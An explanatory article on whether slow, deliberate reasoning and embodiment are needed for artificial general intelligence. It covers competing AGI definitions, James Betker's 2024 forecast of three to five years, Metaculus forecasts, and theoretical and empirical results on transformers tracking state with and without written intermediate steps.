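# Deliberate reasoning and embodiment as requirements for artificial general intelligence, and whether they are near

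## What slow thinking, embodiment and general intelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or only transcribe speech. The leading AI systems of the 2020s grew out of language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Some researchers hold that a language model becomes generally intelligent only when it also gains slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call System 2, and embodiment, which is a way to perceive and act in a world. In June 2024 the machine-learning researcher James Betker estimated when both would arrive and concluded that general intelligence was three to five years away. Researchers use all of these terms in more than one sense, and whether his forecast looks right depends largely on which definitions one uses.

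### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people reach judgements in two ways. The idea goes back at least to William James, who separated associative thought from true reasoning, but its modern form grew out of experiments with logic puzzles. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed one of the first such theories in 1975. Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 around 2000, and Daniel Kahneman popularised them in 2011 with *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

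System 1 thinking is fast and automatic. A woman hears her brother say hello on the phone and knows that something is wrong, without working it out or being able to stop herself from noticing. System 2 thinking is slow and takes effort. To split a restaurant bill among five people, two of whom had no wine, she has to subtract the wine, divide the rest by five, remember the result and add a share of the wine for each of the other three, and she will probably stop talking while she does it.

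Fast and slow thinking can give different answers. In 2005 the psychologist Shane Frederick described a short test made of questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? The answer that comes to mind first is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Later studies found that many people get such questions right at once, while others get them wrong however long they reflect, and psychologists still argue about how real the division between fast and slow thinking is.

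AI researchers adopted these labels to describe machines. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies ordinary language models such as GPT-4o as System 1 because they answer quickly and do poorly on problems with many steps. It classifies "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as System 2 because they write out intermediate steps, and often go back over them, before answering. In a machine, System 2 means computation used to work out a problem before answering, and the term doesn't imply that the machine feels effort or is conscious.

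By that standard, slow thinking in machines is much older than language models. Li and colleagues trace it to the logic programs that dominated AI from the 1960s to the early 1980s, and to Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go programs. In this method, the computer plays out many possible continuations of a game, records how each one ended, and then spends more time on the promising branches and on those it has hardly tried. These systems deliberated well enough, but only on problems that somebody had already reduced to rules. Language models can handle a wider range of problems.

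### Language models, reinforcement learning and policies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A long paragraph takes a few hundred of these rounds. The probability of a whole text is the product of P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t, so each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has produced.

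Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. In the largest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), argues that this task is special because predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

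In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a reward for some of what it does, and adjusts to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its policy maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s, and training changes π to increase the expected sum of rewards. For a Go program, the situation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward is the win or loss at the end. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward might be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For a robot, the situation is a camera image together with the positions of its joints, and the action is a command to its motors.

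Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people have already written. Reinforcement learning does not need human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing only against itself. But reinforcement learning does require computing a reward, which is trivial for Go, fairly easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, and hard for tidying a kitchen.

### What counts as a body

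An embodied agent perceives an environment and acts on it through a body. Under the strictest definition, the body is a physical robot, which operates in real time and can break things when it makes a mistake. A looser definition includes simulated bodies, such as a video game character or a robot arm modelled in a physics simulation. A simulated body can fall over a million times without damage, but it encounters only the physics that programmers included. An even looser definition includes software agents that read the contents of a computer screen and act through key presses, mouse movements and commands. In each case, the agent observes, acts and then observes the result.

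Papers differ on what counts as embodiment. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use the term to refer to robots. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, lists control of "a body or robotic actuators", computer control and tool use as separate abilities under the heading of action. It doesn't list control of a simulated body separately, though "body" would presumably cover it.

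Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, go further and tie embodiment to "embodied sentience", the capacity to have experiences and feel sensations, which they call essential to general intelligence. This seems to conflict with their own remark that AGI is a different project from "strong AI", which aims at machines with subjective experience. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition, partly because scientists have no agreed test for it.

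How much embodiment is left to achieve depends on how the term is defined. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. If a software agent counts as embodied, embodiment has already been achieved, and the open question is how reliable these agents are. The figure has almost no bearing on embodiment if only robots count.

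### Definitions of AGI, and where the body drops out

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about what the term means. After the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society pointed out, neither named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the same article, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models need.

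Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, a definition that leaves room for physical work. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and he and Ben Goertzel popularised it. They define AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves out physical tasks.

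OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing, nursing and construction are economically valuable, so on a plain reading the definition counts physical work. But it requires outperforming humans at only "most" of the work, so a system with no body could qualify if desk work made up enough of the total. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, because a company can drop a line of research for reasons unrelated to its definitions. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not define AGI again.

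Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI, then proposed a framework that grades systems by performance: "Emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person), "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (90th percentile), "Exceptional" (99th) and "Superhuman". It also separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI".

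They wrote that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI, though a body might still prove necessary for acquiring some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require. A body could therefore be part of the definition of AGI or a practical necessity for building it, and someone who rejects the first claim may still accept the second. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object that the framework treats generality as all or nothing and propose five levels instead. With only two values, a robot's rating cannot reflect the extra generality that its physical ability is supposed to add.

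*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To measure this, the paper uses ten broad domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. It adapts the kinds of tests psychologists give to people and gives each domain 10 points out of 100, with a score of 100% meaning AGI.

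| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in attention | 2 | 4 |
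| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without fabrication | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The gain in on-the-spot reasoning, from 0 to 7, is the part of the table closest to System 2. The totals are dated, since they describe models from 2023 and 2025 and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures from this table.

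The equal weights have also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to the total, and he asks whether a machine that retains nothing between sessions deserves that credit towards general intelligence. The total is a plain average, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so strength in one domain offsets a zero in another. This is a bigger problem for the intermediate scores than for the definition, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten domains.

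The abilities left out of the table matter more for the question of embodiment. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately omitted motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. The psychological theory includes these abilities. One standard version lists sixteen broad abilities, among them touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement and skilled bodily control, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory domains that the AI version drops. The closest the AI version comes to a motor skill is speed and accuracy in moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that definitions like this one also exclude autonomous agency, which OpenAI's charter puts first, and don't make clear whether it is enough for a system to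 perform when prompted.

Other proposed tests of general intelligence include physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a version of this, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, among five tasks for judging AGI. The other four were understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a long program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form. But according to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Marcus required success in only three of the five, so a machine could pass his test without being able to cook.

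*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) leaves no such way out. It draws on the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues, and scores generality as

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score),

with every score between 0 and 1. A system with perfect marks for reasoning, vision and language and no ability to sense and move gets 0.5. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues a lack of motor skill costs nothing at all. No experiment could settle which weight is right, since each expresses a decision about what the word "general" should cover.

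Since 2023, Google DeepMind has gradually moved towards treating embodiment as part of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties and list under each the abilities that a generally intelligent system should be expected to show, including motor control. They do not discuss touch, smell and temperature in detail because their importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear, and they do not specify how much a failure of motor control would count against a system that did well elsewhere. In October 2026, when DeepMind announced a new robotics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Infobae's *Google DeepMind abrirá un nuevo laboratorio de robótica en EE.UU* (2026) quoted the company's website as defining AGI by "most cognitive tasks". The same article reported the company's view that AGI must interact with the physical world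 to be truly general. These two statements are consistent only if handling the physical world is itself a cognitive task, or if a system can be an AGI without being truly general.

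## The argument that these ingredients suffice, and the dates put on it

James Betker made his forecast in *General Intelligence (2024)*, which he posted on his personal blog on 3 June 2024 while working at OpenAI. *I've Joined OpenAI* (2022) had announced his move from Google to become a research engineer there. On 14 May 2024, he described on the same blog, in *GPT-4o* (2024), his part in building the company's newest model, which could hold a spoken conversation and process camera images as well as text. He knew the technology first-hand, but he also had a professional stake in its success.

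### Betker's definition of general intelligence

According to Betker, a generally intelligent entity combines three things. The first is a way to observe and interact with a complex environment, which "typically" means a body in the natural world. The second is a robust world model, a learned sense of how that environment behaves, which lets the entity draw quick and reasonably accurate conclusions. Betker identifies this with intuition and System 1. The third is a mechanism for thinking deeply about any topic, which he identifies with System 2.

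The parts work together in a loop. Suppose someone gives a household robot the objective of keeping a tomato plant alive through the summer (the steps are Betker's, but the example isn't). The robot uses slow thinking and its world model to come up with ideas, such as watering the plant daily or moving it into the shade. It picks the best idea and turns it into a plan to water the plant every evening. It carries out the plan and looks at the plant a few days later. Its world model predicted green leaves, but the leaves have turned yellow. It might now update its world model, because this soil evidently holds water longer than expected. Then it thinks slowly again, changes the plan to watering twice a week, and repeats the loop.

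Betker defines an agent as generally intelligent if it can keep this loop going coherently over long periods, whatever the objective. It doesn't have to succeed, since some objectives are too hard and the tomato plant may die of blight despite good care. But the robot must use what it knows to form a plan, adapt the plan as results come in, and still be working towards the same objective in August.

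This is quite different from grading a system on its performance, as Hendrycks and colleagues do across ten domains. A model could answer every exam question correctly and still fail Betker's test because it never pursues an objective for longer than a conversation. A clumsy robot that kept at its objectives for months and learned from its mistakes could pass, even if most adults would do each task better. Betker didn't specify how long "long periods" are, and a requirement of a day would be much easier to meet than one of a year.

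### How he arrived at three to five years

Betker suspected that the world models of 2024 were already good enough. He meant large "omnimodels", single networks such as GPT-4o that handle text, sound and images. He conceded that their robustness was open to debate, but in his experience larger models were more robust, and companies were spending heavily to make them larger. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, held that AI had not yet matched a cat. Betker replied that language models could learn what every cat knows once they could improve themselves by thinking slowly about what they observed. He acknowledged that AI researchers hadn't really seen this kind of self-improvement yet.

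No well-known method for System 2 thinking existed, he wrote. He was nevertheless confident that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, could do it with the computing power already available, and he gave it two to three years. (OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview that September.)

His case for embodiment was that robotics and language models were converging. Robots from companies such as Figure and Unitree could respond to abstract commands like "get up" and "kick ball", and omnimodels could turn sensor input into such commands. He had also tried GPT-4o on walks outdoors, asking it questions about the physical world through his phone's camera, and found it far from perfect but surprisingly capable. The walks are evidence only about perception, since GPT-4o couldn't act on its surroundings through a phone. In the body of the essay he predicted "really impressive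 progress" on embodiment within one to two years. In the summary he made the much bolder claim that embodiment would be ready to combine with the other parts in one to two years.

| Part | Betker's estimate | Counted from 3 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Basically solved | Already available |
| Embodiment | 1–2 years | June 2025 to June 2026 |
| System 2 | 2–3 years | June 2026 to June 2027 |
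| Joining the parts in one loop | 1–2 years more | June 2027 to June 2029 |

Researchers can work on embodiment and System 2 at the same time, so the slower of the two determines when they can start joining the parts. The total is

T = max(embodiment, System 2) + integration,

which gives max(1, 2) + 1 = 3 years at the fast end and max(2, 3) + 2 = 5 years at the slow end, or mid-2027 to mid-2029. One consequence is that embodiment hardly affects the total. It could take a year longer than Betker expected, at either end, and the forecast would stay the same. The forecast depends on System 2 and on integration, and he offered no argument for his estimate of how long integration would take.

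Betker leaned towards three years for something that looked a lot like a generally intelligent, embodied agent, and a few more years to refine it until it convinced critics such as Gary Marcus. In *We Should Slow Down* (August 2026), he didn't give a new date, but he expected enormous technological progress in an extremely short time and wanted governments to slow it down so that society could adapt. He also allowed that AI might prove less transformative than the companies building it believed, in which case he feared a major recession.

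### Three claims in one argument

Betker makes three independent claims: that general intelligence needs each of the parts, that the parts together are enough, and that every part is near.

His definition partly guarantees that each part is needed. By definition, an agent that acts and observes the result must have some kind of environment, and an agent that compares the result with an expectation must have something that produces expectations. Whether the environment has to be physical is an empirical question. If an agent with access only to a computer pursued many kinds of objectives for months and adapted as well as a person would, general intelligence would not require a robot body. Betker allows for this by writing "typically". Similarly, if an agent planned and revised its plans just as well using only a network's immediate answers, slow thinking would be unnecessary.

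The claim that these ingredients suffice would be wrong if engineers combined a good world model, good slow reasoning and a working body, and the agent still lost track of its objective or kept repeating its mistakes. Poor learning could easily cause this. Betker writes that the agent in his loop "might" update its world model after a surprise, as though this were optional, but a robot that never did so would overwater every new tomato plant. His reply to LeCun also relies on this kind of learning, yet he neither listed it as an ingredient nor gave it a date. Retaining new information from experience is also the one ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. An agent might be able to rely on written notes instead, as long as it could find the right ones months later.

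It is also hard to tell whether a test of this claim is fair. Betker asked for System 2 thinking that is "sufficiently good" for the loop. If the combined agent fails, a defender can always reply that its reasoning wasn't good enough yet, so no failure would count against the claim. Researchers can avoid this by measuring reasoning and physical skill separately before joining them, and by deciding in advance what scores would be enough.

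The claim that the ingredients are near is easier to check, since each part of it has a date. Betker's timing would be wrong for embodiment if robots could not carry out coherent strings of actions and make sense of the results by June 2026, for System 2 if it was still missing in June 2027, and for the whole if no agent could sustain the loop by June 2029. Missing these dates would not count against his claims that the ingredients are necessary and that the list is complete. An ingredient that arrives late may still be necessary, and the list may be complete even if researchers take thirty years to build everything on it.

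### Others who thought the main ideas were in place

Several researchers have defended parts of this argument, but not all of it. Scott Lowe's *System 2 Reasoning Capabilities Are Nigh* (2024), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reviews progress towards human-like reasoning and describes the remaining steps to a neural network that could do System 2 reasoning as a person does. It concludes that if current models don't already count as reasoning, very little further progress will get them there. Lowe thus allows that machines may already have had System 2 reasoning in 2024, while Betker thought it was years away. But Lowe was writing only about reasoning, and he could be right about it even if a capable robot body or a lasting memory were still decades away.

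Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made a broader claim in a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He predicted that someone looking back from 2035 would find three fundamental ideas behind increasingly intelligent machines: language models built on transformers, pretraining at increasing scale, and reasoning. He added a growing ability to handle inputs other than text. McGrew was more cautious than the interview's title, saying of the resulting intelligence, "maybe that's AGI, maybe it's something different".

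McGrew's evidence was OpenAI's history. In 2020, when the company had trained GPT-3 but not yet released it, he and his colleagues thought the route ahead was fairly obvious. They would scale up pretraining, extend models to more kinds of input until one could operate a computer, and experiment with test-time compute, which means letting a model compute for longer while it answers. All of this later worked, and he expects the next decade to bring refinements of the same ideas. But he was recalling the plan five years later, when he already knew which ideas had succeeded. He also called reasoning a "missing piece" that OpenAI really started developing in 2021, so the models of 2025 might be missing something too.

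Even if McGrew is right, AGI need not be near. He expected the refinements to be extremely hard, and progress in reasoning to slow as laboratories used up the easy improvements. Pretraining already gave diminishing returns, he said, because a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore multiplies the computation required by the same factor. If one step up takes ten times the computation, two steps take a hundred times. Betker's hope that scale would make world models more robust may well be correct, but on McGrew's account each improvement takes far more computation than the last.

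The two also disagree about whether a body is part of general intelligence. Betker thinks it normally is, while McGrew did not include robotics among his fundamental ideas and treated it as a use of intelligent systems that language models make easier. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, but McGrew said a company such as Physical Intelligence could build on existing models and spend only months on a whole range of problems, including folding laundry and packing egg crates. He thought robotics was at the end of its research stage and between months and a few years from commercial use.

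### How the definition moves the date

Forecasts for AGI differ by years, even among people who have seen the same systems, and part of the reason is that they are predicting different things. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions that illustrate this. The easier one is about the first "weakly general" AI. An earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system that could do four things:

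- reliably pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with the system by text and try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
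- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game, so a bundle of specialised programs wouldn't count. A typical college-educated person could easily do all of this, and none of it involves a robot. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is probably the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an adversary.

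Metaculus's harder question is about the first "general" AI, which must meet requirements that only some people could meet. A prediction market that copies the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, lists a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the system must also have a high level of expertise in various fields, pass challenging intelligence tests and have robust robotic abilities. The robotics requirement is to assemble something like a scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car.

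The median forecasts for both questions moved closer during 2026. The June, July and October figures come from Metaculus's list of questions at the time.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

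The gap may reflect more than the time robots need to catch up with software, because the harder question adds a longer and richer Turing test and a requirement for wide expertise, as well as the model car. If the Turing test is the main obstacle in the easier question, the tougher version could account for much of the gap. To isolate the effect of embodiment, Metaculus would have to ask the harder question again without the robotic test. If we assume that this version would still take at least as long as the easier question, the October forecasts give a rough upper limit of about three years on the time the robotic test adds.

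These forecasts are also very uncertain. In October 2026, the middle half of the probability for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The Decoder reported that the median for that question once moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. For weakly general AI, the middle half began on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast, so forecasters were giving roughly a one in four chance that such a system already existed. A past date is possible because, under the question's earlier wording, the date that counts is when developers first describe the successful system in public, even if judges accept it only later.

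Executives at AI companies have also given dates, but they define AGI more vaguely. Greg Brockman made the most extreme claim, that "we're there" already. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, or the end of 2030 at the earliest, and by May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner. He grew more confident partly because of progress with agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason for some caution about his dates.

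Hassabis has been more specific about what AI still lacks. In an April interview he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and greater consistency. The list, as Tom's Guide reported it, doesn't include a body, although his company holds that AGI must interact with the physical world to be truly general. Betker treats continual learning as an optional step in his loop. Reasoning is still on the list because models that can solve difficult mathematics problems also make basic logical mistakes.

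## Why one pass through a network may not be enough

Betker treated slow thinking as a separate part of general intelligence that a good world model could not replace. The most precise reason to agree with him comes from how transformers compute. A transformer is a stack of layers, perhaps 32 in a small language model and 80 in a larger one, and the text passes through the whole stack once for each new token. At each position in the text, a layer uses what the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. It processes all positions at once, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Within one pass, a chain of results in which each depends on the last can therefore have only about as many steps as the stack has layers.

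### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone keeps swapping two of them. Where does each cup end up?

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
| 3 and 5 | A C E D B |

A person tracking the order of objects in a row as pairs are swapped applies each swap to the latest order, so a thousand swaps take a thousand steps, each depending on the one before. A network with 32 layers can't carry out that many sequential steps in one pass.

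But the network can combine the swaps before applying them to the cups. The first two swaps together move whatever is in position 1 to position 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. The last two together move 1 to 5, 3 to 1, and 5 to 3. Neither calculation depends on the other's result, so the network can do both at the same time and join the results in the next round. Cup B, for example, goes from 2 to 1 in the first pair of swaps and from 1 to 5 in the second, which agrees with the table. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so n swaps take about log₂ n rounds. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds, and a million take 20.

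Trained networks seem to find this shortcut by themselves. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track rearrangements of three or five items, then examined and altered the models' internal activity. The models combined neighbouring stretches of moves into longer ones, layer by layer, and the researchers found no sign that they worked through the moves one at a time. Some models first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements.

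The number of rounds still grows with n, however, while the number of layers is fixed. The model can avoid this problem by writing down the row after every swap. To write each new row, it needs only the previous row and the next swap, which is a short calculation however long the sequence is. Each written row then goes back into the first layer as input, so the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. This method produces a lot of text, since a thousand swaps require a thousand written rows.

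### What the theorems prove

A cleverer shortcut might still let a fixed number of layers track the cups through any number of swaps. One exists for three cups, because the network can get the answer from a couple of running counts, which a fixed number of layers can compute. Whether one exists for five cups is a question about circuits, the networks of logic gates that computer scientists use to classify problems.

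TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, where the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input's length and a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ is the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The doubling shortcut shows that tracking the cups is in NC¹. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give one for every problem in the class.

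Earlier work showed that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, such a transformer cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

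Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, if anything; still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
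| Proportional to n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in this table hold for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and several depend on unproved conjectures like the one about TC⁰ and NC¹. The abilities depend on idealised versions of the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that each attention head, the component that looks up earlier positions, spreads its attention evenly over the best matches and ignores everything else. They also slightly changed how a standard transformer rescales numbers between layers.

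Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed instead that the network rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. Without intermediate steps, such a network is weaker still. It cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, so it cannot track the cups. This result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. With T steps, the network can reproduce any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per step, although the proof allows a different network for each input length. Fixed precision is unrealistic in one respect, since Merrill and colleagues note that such a network cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long text.

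### What they leave open about trained models

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are finite. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated that, by their construction, 32 layers are enough for tasks like the cups on inputs up to 107 symbols long, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Each doubling of the length requires only about four more layers. A large model could therefore, in principle, use a single pass to track the cups through more swaps than anyone is likely to ask about.

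Training may not find the weights that would solve the problem in one pass. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the five-item problem with 60 possible answers. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 moves. They tracked well over one move per layer, as the doubling shortcut would predict, but each network failed on longer sequences. Networks that wrote down every intermediate result were right every time on sequences of up to 128 moves, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced these written results with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing. On an easier problem that a fixed number of layers can solve at any length, networks trained without written steps got only a quarter of the longest sequences right.

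Ordinary language models do much worse than the theory allows. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, sequences of two rearrangements of five items. The model got 3 of 100 right when it answered immediately and 96 of 100 when it wrote intermediate steps. The theoretical limit concerns very long inputs, so it can't explain failure on two rearrangements, and Lee says the theorem does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. The model usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. It probably never learned to combine rearrangements in one pass because nothing in its training required it to.

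Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents by reasoning, and Sonnet typically used about 27,700 reasoning tokens on each. Four other models solved none, and one of those ran out of its allowance of 32,768 tokens every time. Being able to write out steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them accurate for long enough. In another setup, the language model only listed who swapped with whom, and a simple program applied the swaps in order. All seven models that Lee tested this way at every length solved every document, and Sonnet's median time fell from 136 seconds to 10. Lee works for a company and was testing his own method on only five documents per length, so the ranking of models means little. But the result shows that the sequential part of the work can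 be done outside the language model.

Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game can be as hard as the cups problem when the moves name only the squares a piece leaves and enters. They show the same for running computer code and for keeping track of who holds what in a long story. The evidence on mathematics is less clear. He and colleagues took open reasoning models, let them write out their reasoning, replaced it with filler and made them answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. They treat that remaining share as the part of the benchmark that a model can solve without sequential work. That seems too strong to me, since these models had learned to rely on written reasoning, and a model trained to answer immediately might keep more of its accuracy.

 

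### The argument from novelty

Another argument for slow thinking concerns unfamiliar problems rather than long ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging intelligence by skill, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task. We can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because the person had to learn the game with abilities that are also useful for other things, but we can't infer it from the skill of a program built to play chess.

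Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If we leave out the weights in his formula, a system that reaches a given level of skill at a task scores

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met, priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant practice it has had since. If one program learns a new card game in 20 rounds and another needs 20 million to play equally well, the quick learner is more intelligent by this measure, provided both started with the same knowledge.

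*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet turned his definition of intelligence into a set of visual puzzles called ARC, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a test might measure only a talent for that kind of puzzle.

Chollet's definition doesn't mention deliberation, so linking it to System 2 requires a further argument. A system has no ready answer to recall on a truly new task, so it presumably has to work one out. That is plausible, but a network that learned new skills from a few examples and then answered instantly would score very well by Chollet's definition. *System-2 Reasoning via Generality and Adaptation* counts generality and adaptation as components of System 2 reasoning, which makes System 2 necessary for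 handling novelty, but only by definition.

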